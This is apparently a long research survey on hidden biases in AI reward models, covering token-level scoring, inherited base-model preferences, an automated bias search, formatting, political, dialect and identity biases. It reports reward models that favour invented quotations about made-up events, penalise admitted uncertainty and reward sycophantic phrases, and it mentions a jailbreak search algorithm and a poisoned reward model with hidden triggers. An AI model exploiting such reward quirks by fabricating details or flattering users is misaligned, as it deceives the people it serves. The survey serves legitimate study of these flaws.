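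A second experiment supports the explanation. The researchers asked for the worst thing ever and scored the vocabulary again. If a low score on the "best thing" question meant that the reward model ranked a group as bad, words for that group should score higher on the "worst thing" question. They added each token's scores for the two questions and sorted by the sum. In the Gemma-based model from the table, "Jews", "Africans", "Asians", "blacks" and "Hispanics" were all near the bottom, so they scored poorly as answers to either question. "Whites" and "Germans" were there too. "Muslims", "gays" and "Republicans" were near the bottom of the Llama-based model's list.

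This pattern, which the researchers call "linguistic erasure", looks more like a penalty on mentioning a group than a low value placed on it. A developer would want a low score for "Jews" as the worst thing ever, and "blacks" is a strange answer to either question, so the harm would come if the penalty carried over to ordinary answers that mention these groups, which the experiment does not test. The researchers also did not check the preference data for the imbalance they describe, so their explanation of the cause remains a hypothesis.

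Some tokens, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both the "best" and "worst" questions. For the "best" question, scores in nine of the ten models rose more steeply with a word's emotional tone among positive words than among negative ones. For the "worst" question, this pattern reversed in only five models. The researchers compare it to people's habit of weighing good features more when choosing what to keep and bad features more when choosing what to drop. They suggest that asking raters only which answer is better may leave reward models poor at telling bad answers apart, an ability that safety training needs. This is also untested, because none of their experiments changed the question put to raters.

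In all ten models, words that are more common in English also tended to score higher on the "best" question. But positive words are more common in English, and when the researchers controlled for emotional tone, the effect remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". There is no obvious reason for a reward model to favour common words, so the researchers suspect that the preference comes from the base model, which was trained to predict ordinary text.

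### Comparison with 1.8 million human choices

A ranking of words can show a bias only when compared with something else, so the researchers compared the reward models' rankings with human ratings from EloEverything. This website shows visitors two Wikipedia items with pictures, asks "Which do you rank higher?", and turns the choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess. The data covered 7,530 items and 1,805,124 choices by 12,515 users. Because many items are phrases, the researchers had the reward models score whole item names as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

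The average τ between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, with values from 0.22 to 0.39 across the ten models. Between pairs of reward models, the average was 0.55. Ignoring ties, this means a reward model and the users put about 64% of item pairs in the same order, compared with about 78% for two reward models. Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The users ranked "The Holocaust" last, and most of the reward models ranked it substantially higher.

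| Item | Rank among users | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The correlation of 0.29 is weak evidence that reward models misrepresent people. The site's users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they answered a vaguer question. Two people could also disagree about gravity and sliced bread without either being wrong. The gap for "Black people" is harder to dismiss, because it is thousands of places wide and in the direction the single-word lists suggested. The disagreement among the reward models can be judged without a human standard, because they scored the same items on the same question. It matters because developers often treat models with similar benchmark results as interchangeable.

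### Preferences inherited from the base model

For the 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues used two dictionaries from psychology instead of relying on impressions of word lists. One sorts words into agency, or individual goals ("success", "skills", "freedom"), and communion, or relationships ("love", "friends", "family"). The other covers five moral themes: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half asking for something good and half for something bad, and compared how the models ranked the dictionary words.

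On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "freedom" higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "love" higher. The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or about 0.4 standard deviations between the averages). Both groups still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-ranked tokens. The Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

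The negative questions check what these ranks mean. If a reward model ranks agency as good, agency words should fall when the question asks for the worst thing, and they did. The difference between the two families also reversed as expected for agency, but not for authority, loyalty or sanctity. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher on both kinds of question, which suggests a general preference for those words as answers rather than a judgement that authority is good.

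The same split already exists in the base models. The researchers measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. Llama ranked agency words higher on the positive questions, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. This was true of both the versions trained to follow instructions and the raw versions, which had only learned to predict text.

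The researchers then tested whether preference training would erase the difference. They trained new reward models from the two base models with the same settings and data, using either Skywork's 77,000 preference pairs or between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. They scored the full vocabulary every 1,000 training steps. With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stayed the same without closing. The Gemma-based model moved toward agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based one toward communion words such as "families".

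In the Unified Feedback runs, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen 2.5, leaned toward communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and their gap to the Llama-based models persisted at 106,000 pairs. The gap was also large in the published Ray2333 models, whose developer had used more than 630,000 pairs. However, the developer's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its tendencies.

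These experiments used small models and LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might erase more of the base model. Skywork built its V2 series with 40 million pairs, almost 400 times the largest number tested here, so these results do not show how much of the base model remains in that series.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found something similar in trained policies. They gave language models short scenes in which, for example, someone asks a baking expert about a bad cake, and inferred from the replies how much weight each model put on being informative and on being kind. They trained eight policies, one for every combination of two base models, two sets of preference data and two training methods. The largest shifts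 in these weights came in the first quarter of training, and the base model appeared to matter more than the data or the method. The design may understate the effect of the data, because half of the policies trained against the same published reward model regardless of the dataset, which gave the dataset less opportunity to influence them.

Inheritance also means that the base model's preferences affect the policy twice, through its starting probabilities and through the reward. If a base model is twice as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and a reward model built from it scores "freedom" half a point higher, then at β = 1 the policy is 3.3 times as likely to answer "freedom" as "love". Penalising the policy for moving away from its base model cannot fix this, because the reward favours the same answers as the base model. The researchers did not train a policy to measure the effect.

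An outsider who read every pair in the preference data would not find an inherited preference, because the network had it before training on those pairs began.

### The reward implied by two language models

The follow-up also searches for preferences in the "implicit" reward, which comes from the log ratio of an answer's probabilities in two language models. Christian and colleagues point out that the two models need not be related. For almost any pair, the calculation gives the reward that would turn the first model into the second.

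In practice the raw ratio is nearly useless for searching a whole vocabulary. Most tokens are absurd answers with tiny probabilities, and a token that goes from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has a huge ratio although neither model would ever produce it. The researchers therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

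p is the token's probability in the first model, and q is its probability in the second. Swapping the models flips the sign of every score and reverses the ranking. The cases below use invented probabilities to show the effect of the weighting.

| Token | p | q | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common answer that becomes more common | 10% | 50% | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| A junk token | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million | 9.2 | 0.00000005 |
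| A rare word made 100 times likelier | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 0.0002 |

The weighting removes the junk, but it also pushes the third case far down the ranking. A word that training had made a hundred times more likely would rank below many tokens whose probability had barely changed. The weighted score is best read as a guide to the differences a user would notice, because it no longer measures the implied reward.

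With Gemma's 2-billion-parameter model as the first and Llama's 3-billion-parameter model as the second, the highest of 85,517 shared tokens was "Freedom", at 0.50. The two lowest were a marker for bold text, at −0.51, and "Love", at −0.39. The researchers repeated this for all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The contrast didn't come from the researchers' choice of dictionaries, because they searched the whole vocabulary. However, they did choose the question, and words of this kind are natural answers to a question about "the greatest thing ever".

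To check the score, the researchers planted a preference in the small Gemma model. They trained it on 360 examples in which the answer to a question like the ones above was one of ten words from the authority list (respect, authority, tradition, honor, obedience, permission, hierarchy, leadership, duty and compliance). The trained model answered all nine held-out questions with one of these words. The researchers then compared it with the original Gemma using eight candidate formulas, including the raw log ratio. Four, including the weighted score, placed all ten planted words in the top ten. The weighted score and one other formula did best when the questions were given without the chat formatting used in training. The researchers chose the weighted score because the other formula is not symmetric when the two models are swapped.

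This was an easy test of whether the method finds hidden preferences. The planted preference was so strong that anyone who asked the model the question once would have seen it, and the held-back questions were rewordings of the training questions. The researchers also used the experiment to pick the formula, so it isn't independent evidence that the formula works. The experiment does show that the score can recover an exact list of words without anyone specifying what to look for, and that the score stayed close to zero on the other moral themes.

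### How far one-word answers reach

Scoring every token is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring one-token answer to a given question, whereas a hand-written set of counterfactual pairs could miss it. The guarantee doesn't cover longer answers, and many words span several tokens. Llama favours the tokens "Cur", "Har" and "Wis" more than Gemma does, and these are probably the beginnings of "Curiosity", "Harmony" and "Wisdom". An inspector who asked a reward model to name the best AI company would have the same problem with any company whose name spans several tokens.

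Christian and colleagues also searched for longer high-scoring answers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm attackers use to find text that breaks a chatbot's safeguards. It starts from a string of fixed length, uses the network's gradients to guess which token swaps would raise the score, tries them and keeps the best. It can miss better answers, and much of what it finds is nonsense. On the Gemma-based Ray2333 model, a bold marker followed by "LIFE." scored 9.4, more than twice the score of the best single token. For "What is the worst thing ever?" one search produced a string that begins "PHD HERE" and ends with "This famous response WINS!" A policy would be unlikely to write that, but the string suggests that the reward model responds to claims of expertise and popularity.

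One-word answers can't be long-winded, flattering, evasive or badly formatted, so the searches would have missed every preference in the previous section. They would also miss most conditional preferences, because all 54 questions in the follow-up are variations on one question. Testing whether the penalty on words for minority groups affects real answers requires scoring whole passages, as the studies on opinions and dialect do.

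Comparing two language models is easier to extend to other contexts, because a single pass through a language model gives the probabilities of every possible next token. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs a model and its base model over ordinary web text, records the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most at each position, and counts which tokens turn up most often. The web text need not be related to the training. On models with planted biases, one pass surfaced tokens related to more than a third of the biases. For a model whose behaviour depended on the user's language, text in many languages revealed behaviours that the usual web text had not. However, the method inspects the trained policy, so it can't detect a reward model's preference that never reached the policy.

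## An automated search for preferences in Skywork-Reward-V2

Scoring every possible answer works only for single words, so anyone inspecting longer answers has to choose which attributes to test and will miss any preference they don't think of. Wang and colleagues had a language model choose the attributes, whereas an earlier group had listed them by hand.

### Fifteen attributes chosen by hand

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) starts from two answers that a reward model has already ranked. For each of 15 attributes, such as clarity or harmlessness, GPT-4o edits the winner to make it worse in that respect and the loser to make it better. If an edit reverses the ranking, the attribute probably mattered to the original choice. An attribute's "preference flip rate" is the share of comparisons that its edits reverse.

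The researchers used this method to compare two versions of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, which differ only in their training data. For a question about a phone number, both versions preferred an answer that revealed nothing private. Making that answer less relevant or less assertive reversed the first version's ranking. Among the edits that most lowered the score the second version gave the answer, only those to sensitivity and informativeness reversed its ranking. The second version seems to have been responding to the privacy problem, which fits its training on comparisons about harmful answers.

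The second version correctly preferred a refusal to help someone bet on dog fights, but it scored the refusal higher when GPT-4o edited the text to be disrespectful to the user or to include false information. Two newer reward models with 8 billion parameters also preferred disrespectful edits.

Edits often fail to reverse a ranking, especially for long answers. On a dataset whose answers run to about 800 words, the researchers found reversals from both sides in only 33% of comparisons. The method also can't find a preference that isn't on the list, and a list is unlikely to include a preference for triple spaces between words.

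### How the search works

Wang's group searched the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which was then first on RewardBench 2. It is the model that the tests of length and hedging called Skywork-Llama-8B. The search uses only the scores and works as follows:

1. The researchers write descriptions of 20 topics, such as requests for medical advice or for help with a workplace email. One language model invents scenarios for each topic, and another writes several user prompts for each scenario.
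2. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and guesses which attributes go with the scores. The researchers reverse the scores first, so the model looks for what the "worst" answers have in common. They also don't tell it that the scores come from a reward model, because it might then repeat biases it had read about. Merging similar guesses leaves 64 attributes per topic.
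4. GPT-5 mini adds each attribute to existing answers with as few other changes as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better.
5. The search keeps the 16 attributes that best combine a high bias strength with a low opinion from the judge. A language model proposes four variations of each, and the search returns to step 4. After four rounds of variations it has tested 320 attributes.
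6. Up to ten survivors per topic go through a stricter test on unseen prompts, with rewriters from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything they think people wouldn't mind.

In symbols, the definition of a bias given earlier is

R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

R(A) is the bias strength. J(A) is the judge's average verdict, where each pair counts 1 if the judge prefers the version with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. A preference that Claude shares therefore never counts as a bias, however strong.

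To check that the rewriters changed only the intended attribute, the researchers showed a language model pairs of original and rewritten answers and asked it to name the difference. A second model rated 93% of these guesses as the same or nearly the same as the intended attribute.

To see whether the rounds of variation help, the researchers also ran a search that tested 320 attributes at once and one with fewer, larger rounds. The search with the most rounds did best, but they ran each version only once and only six topics produced results.

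### Ten confirmed biases

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. The researchers tested these on another set of unseen prompts, and ten passed. To pass, a candidate needed a statistically significant result from both the reward model and the judge with at least two of the three rewriters.

| Topic of the prompts | Attribute | Bias strength across the three rewriters | How often the judge preferred it |
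|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Short quotation from a named official or agency, with no source | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8–18% |
| The model's own consciousness | Explanations of technical terms in brackets | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26–39% |
| The model's own consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11–12% |
| Political opinions | Opening that promises objective analysis "as an AI" | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36–41% |
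| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise of vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9–36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17–26% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11–55% |
| Unethical requests | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12–33% |
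| Unethical requests | Common mistakes that lead to discovery | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21–57% |

Some of the rejected candidates are still hidden preferences. Ending an answer to a Python question with "Hope this helps!" added about 0.9 points with all three rewriters. The judge had no preference, so the phrase isn't a bias by the definition above, but a policy trained on these scores could still learn to add it.

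Other candidates failed because their effect depended on the rewriter. For TikTok video ideas, long bullet points scored 6.37 points higher when GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, but only 0.27 and 0.99 points higher with the other two rewriters. The search used only GPT-5 mini, so it could select for effects specific to that rewriter, and the later test with three rewriters exposed this.

The ten confirmed biases may have another explanation. The researchers published random examples of their pairs, and in many of them the original answer is a bare refusal. In one pair, the original answer is "I can't fulfill that request", and the rewriter added a sentence about the mistakes that get people caught sneaking into concerts. The reward model may favour a refusal with some content over one with none, in which case almost any relevant sentence would have raised the score. Adding a neutral sentence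 of the same length would test this.

### Triple spaces between words

The researchers were most surprised by the preference for triple spaces and offer no explanation for it. The discovery began with a typo in a sampled answer to a question about politics, which led the language model to generate the hypothesis that spelling mistakes might matter.

| Round | Attribute | Bias strength | How often the judge preferred it |
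|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalised both kinds of error, so the first two guesses were wrong. The search kept them because its filter on bias strength discards at most 40% of the candidates in a round. If it had dropped every attribute with a negative bias strength, it would have discarded this line of guesses before reaching spacing.

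The researchers then measured the effect of triple spaces for all 20 topics. The bias strength was 2.37 for people seeking agreement with a conspiracy theory and 2.31 for questions about the model's consciousness. It was −2.20 for Python questions, −2.34 for explanations of scientific concepts and −3.68 for workplace emails. The average was positive for 13 topics and negative for seven. The average over all 20 was about 0.07, so pooling the topics would have hidden the preference.

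### Invented details about made-up events

One topic consisted of questions about events that sound plausible but never happened. An honest assistant can only say it has no record of them. In one example, a user asks whether a newspaper corrected a poll. In the original answer, the assistant says it can't provide information about specific articles. The rewritten answer adds that the editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", said "That's false." The reward model scored answers with quotations of this kind 1.10 to 1.29 points higher.

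The researchers suspected that the quotation was one case of a wider preference, so they wrote a broader attribute by hand, the inclusion of specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. They told the rewriters to keep the length the same and not to turn refusals into answers or answers into refusals. The bias strength was 2.52, with a margin of error of 0.51, and the judge preferred the invented details only 15.6% of the time.

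For a single pair of answers, a gap of 2.52 points corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that raters choose the invented version. At β = 1, it would multiply the policy's odds of giving that answer by about 12. The reward model also lowers the scores of answers that admit uncertainty, so training on it would push a policy toward unsupported claims in two ways. Wang and colleagues speculate that such scores help explain why training with human feedback can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate.

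The search had found only the narrow version. Its descriptions can cover a special case of a broader preference, or something merely correlated with it, so the researchers recommend that a person read the pairs afterwards.

### What the search can miss

The researchers also tested whether the language model in step 3 would guess a known preference. They chose three attributes that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They used the same reward model as both the model under inspection and the judge. Whenever an answer had the attribute, they added a fixed bonus to its score from the model under inspection and subtracted the same amount from its score from the judge. They then added random noise to both scores to stand in for everything else that affects them.

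For the "Sure" opening, they kept the bonus fixed and increased the noise. The language model still often guessed the attribute when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It seems to name noticeable features of the answers, whether or not they track the scores closely, so the later steps have to remove the wrong guesses.

The language model's success depended heavily on how common the attribute was, and it did best when many of the sampled answers had the attribute and many didn't. If every answer has lists, or none does, the scores can't show whether lists matter. Each measurement rests on only ten runs, so the exact success rates are uncertain, but the need for both kinds of answer follows from the design of step 3.

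The rounds of variation partly make up for this. Five of the 17 candidates, including triple spaces, appeared in none of the sampled answers the researchers checked. But each variation starts from an earlier guess, so the search still needs a guess close to the preference. If none of the six language models mentioned a particular company, a preference for praise of that company would probably go unnoticed.

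The other limits the researchers name mostly concern coverage. The prompts are synthetic and come from a handwritten list of topics, so they may not match what users ask. Since 13 topics produced nothing, the researchers think more biases remain, though probably no obvious one that affects most answers. The cost of the judge limited them to the Skywork V2 series, and they didn't test generative reward models.

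*RewardExplainer* (2026) later applied a similar idea to another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. The researchers generated explanations for its scores on 50 pairs of answers and tested the explanations with counterfactual pairs. They identified six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Further training on data built from these biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy.

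### Bold text, lists and emojis

Before the main search, Wang and colleagues checked their method on formatting, where earlier work had found strong preferences. Across 512 varied prompts, bold text was the only one of seven formatting features that the Skywork model favoured, with a bias strength of 0.39, compared with 0.02 for lists. For how-to guides, the bias strength was 1.04 for bold text and 2.30 for lists. Many readers want a list in a how-to guide, so the preference for lists there may be sensible.

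In the earlier work, *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers with a given feature and removed only that feature, which gave 200 pairs per feature. The table gives the share of pairs in which each system preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half. A system that ignored formatting would score 50%.

| System | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
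| GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic, a generative model | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias, a retrained FsfairX | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| Zephyr, implicit reward from a DPO model | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

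OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers trained further to remove several biases, but not formatting biases. Its preference for bold text fell, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, which resembles bias substitution.

These preferences partly reflect the training data. In votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones had bold text. In comparisons that GPT-4 judged for the AlpacaEval benchmark, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. As with the lists discussed earlier, a reward model would learn this association whether or not the formatting itself influenced the raters.

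Zhang's group removed every training pair in which either answer had bold text or lists. This deleted 57% of the pairs and eliminated the bias, but the reward model's accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. In a similar experiment, a reward model trained without any bold text still preferred it in 57.5% of 200 pairs. That is only just distinguishable from chance, but it is what one would expect if some of the preference came from the base model.

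A second approach worked better. The researchers trained a reward model to produce two scores that together predicted the raters' choices. A training penalty pushed the first score to be unrelated to the amount of bold text or the number of list items, and the second to track them. The second score absorbs the preference for formatting and can be dropped. This cut the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Like the subtraction method used on length, it works only for features that someone has already identified and can count. A later section describes how the group also showed that a tiny amount of biased data can create a formatting preference.

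Benchmarks for reward models can contain the same cues. *UNMASK* (2026) ran an automated search for shortcuts on the answers in RewardBench 2, without using a reward model. In one of the benchmark's six parts, length and formatting were the main features that marked losing answers. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time it appeared. A high rank on RewardBench 2, such as Skywork's, may therefore partly reflect style preferences that match the benchmark's.

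### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

All of these methods treat the reward model as a box that turns text into a number. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for examining the calculation inside. The activations at each layer are hard to read, because a single number among the thousands rarely means anything by itself. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild them as a sum of a few "features" out of a dictionary of tens of thousands:

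activation ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + a constant

Each f is a fixed direction representing one feature, and its z measures how strongly that feature is present. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activations while keeping nearly all z values at zero. Because only a few features are active at once, people can often name them by reading the texts that activate them. Unlike the subtraction method used on length, an autoencoder finds its directions without examples of a chosen attribute.

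In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann applied this to a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on Anthropic's public preference data. They trained autoencoders with 32,000 features on six of its layers. They took the 2,000 pairs of answers with the largest score gaps, used a fast approximation to pick the 300 features that seemed to matter most, and removed them one at a time to see how the score changed.

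Some of the features the search found were crude. One lowered the score when an answer contained "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Several others penalised web addresses, reacting even to the slashes in them. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and so did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong.

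The explanations were incomplete, however. Removing the relevant features usually closed only part of the score gap, even when the researchers removed several at once. Features in the later layers were harder to interpret. Some that responded to famous names and film titles seemed important, but Riggs couldn't use them to raise a score. All the test prompts were short. Riggs thought a better reward model would have fewer such silly features.

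In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether the method works better than reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they share and testing the guess. Another searched the preference data for "https://" and found it only in the preferred answer in 199 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 940, so a simple count would have exposed the penalty on web addresses. Riggs replied that features also help to check a counterfactual pair, because they can show that an edit changed something else that affects the score, such as the final punctuation. Wang's group also tried autoencoders and found them less effective than its own search at finding undesirable features that raise the score.

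Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built the autoencoder into the reward model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They cut a Llama model off at its middle layer, attached a trained autoencoder, and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the features, so each feature's weight can be read directly. A feature that GPT-4o labelled as harmful advice had a negative weight, and one labelled as calculations and programming had a positive weight. Changing the weight of a safety feature raised the scores of safe answers and left other scores almost unchanged. The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters.

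The labels are approximate. One of the three example texts for the feature labelled "Ethical considerations" is a stock closing line that invites further questions. An inspector who read only the labels would think the model rewards ethics, when part of what it rewards may be a polite ending. The design also produces a new reward model and doesn't explain an existing one, so it helps only if the developer adopts it.

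Two projects apply autoencoders to existing reward models. Both start from a suspected preference, as the hand-written list did. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features related to safety by comparing the chosen and rejected answers in safety data. *SteerRM* (2026) uses pairs of answers with different styles to find features that respond to formatting, then suppresses those features during scoring without retraining the model.

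*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested autoencoders on a deliberately poisoned 7-billion-parameter reward model. Classifiers detected problems far better from autoencoder features than from raw activations. For hidden triggers and injected text, suppressing the identified features also corrected the scores better than suppressing 200 random features. For paraphrased answers, suppressing random features worked about as well, so the identified features were probably not the cause of that problem.

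## Scores that favour some groups, opinions and model makers

Researchers have found that some ordinary reward models give higher scores to a political position, a way of speaking or the style of one company's chatbot. They found no sign that anyone intended these preferences.

### Survey answers and political statements

Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with public opinion. The main test used OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from Pew surveys of Americans, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Yang scored every answer option and turned the scores for each question into shares:

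share of an option = e^r(option) / sum of e^r over all the options

The policy formula given earlier produces these shares when β = 1 and the base model finds every option equally likely. Yang then measured how closely the shares matched each group's answers, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

The size of the match depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people of known background, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Part of that range may come from differences in the scale of the models' scores. Suppose 60% of a group choose the first of two options. A reward model that scores this option 0.1 points higher than the other gives it a share of 52.5%, for a match of 0.925. A model that scores it 5 points higher favours the same option but gives it a share of 99.3%, for a match of 0.607.

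The order of the groups was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between the seven reward models' orderings. The closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. This match could arise without shared views, because a reward model with nearly equal scores produces nearly even shares, which puts it closest to whichever groups are most divided among themselves. Yang also put a description of a group into the prompt to see whether the scores moved toward that group's answers. The effects were small, and most of the reward models matched the groups better without the description.

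Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested political lean more directly. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and similar in style and length. Three published reward models all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was stronger in the larger models, but the models also differ in training data.

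Two of the three models that Fulay's group tested, UltraRM and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, also seem to be among Yang's seven. Their scores favour left-leaning political statements, but on surveys they are closest to the answers of less-educated Southerners. These results are compatible because the surveys also cover science and personal relationships, and because Yang compared whole distributions of answers while Fulay's group compared two positions. An inspector who reported only one result would mislead readers.

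The lean also varied by topic. Summing the terms of the researchers' regression shows that the published models scored the left-leaning statement about 1.4 points higher on climate change and the right-leaning one about 0.1 points higher on taxation.

Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models only on true and false statements and answers. They used three sizes of the open Pythia language model and four datasets: science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. None of the data was labelled for political preference, yet 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset gave left-leaning statements higher scores.

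The researchers tested two explanations. The first was political content in the data, but they had found little (about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others) and had removed it before training. The second was wording, since a reward model could confuse false statements with right-leaning ones if both contained more words like "not". A simple model that counts short word sequences showed a matching lean only for the facts written by language models, so wording doesn't explain the lean for the other data.

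The cause of this left lean is unclear. All 12 reward models were built on the same family of base models, so they could have inherited it, like the preferences for "freedom" and "love" that Christian and colleagues traced to Llama and Gemma. Some political statements also make factual claims. If the left-leaning statement about climate change is closer to the science, a reward model trained on science questions should score it higher, and the higher score would reflect accuracy rather than political bias. This argument is harder to make for labour unions, where the models trained on facts also leaned left. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements better.

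### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models work equally well for speakers of African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, each with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and translated all the text into the dialect using rules that its speakers had checked. They counted how often each of 17 reward models scored the better answer higher, before and after translation.

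All 17 reward models did worse on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one example, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. When the question was in mainstream English, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that supplied a PIN. When the question read "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model scored the answer with the PIN higher.

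The researchers also compared scores for the same answer in the two varieties, which gave weaker evidence. On the rule-based translations, every model scored mainstream English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference.

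The human-written texts are mostly social media posts with no prompt, which is unusual input for a reward model. The translation rules respell words to reflect pronunciation, and one translated answer contains "uploat" for "upload". The automated search of Skywork's model found that spelling mistakes lower its score, so some of the preference for mainstream English may be a penalty on odd spelling.

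All 17 models also scored answers in mainstream English higher when the user had written in African American Language. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is more clearly a fault, because a reward model that ranks answers less accurately for one group of users will train a worse chatbot for them.

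### Answers that open with an identity

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put a short statement such as "I am a woman." at the start of an answer and measured how the reward changed. They trained the reward models themselves, from seven base models and several public datasets. The table covers a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using answers from Reddit's legal advice forum that readers had voted up or down. Without any prefix, this model ranked 79% of the test pairs correctly.

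| Opening added to an answer | How often it beats the same answer without the opening | Change in accuracy when only the worse answer has the opening (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | 98.8% | −18.0 |
| "I am a man." | 93.0% | −3.7 |
| "I am black." | 99.4% | −15.2 |
| "I am hispanic." | 94.7% | −11.6 |
| "I am white." | 90.6% | −4.7 |

Adding any of the identity statements to the start of an answer raised its score at least 90% of the time, so much of the effect is a preference for answers in which the writer states an identity. In direct comparisons, the same answer scored higher with "I am a woman." than with "I am a man." about 90% of the time, and higher with "I am black." than with "I am white." about 79% of the time. This is the opposite of the pattern in the one-word tests, where words for minority groups received some of the lowest scores.

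The direction of the preference depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit data favoured women over men, whatever their base model. Reward models trained on Anthropic's preference data, where a chatbot wrote the answers, preferred answers without an opening, and among the racial openings they tended to score "I am black." lowest. It is strange for a chatbot to claim to be a woman, though a person giving advice on a forum might well do so.

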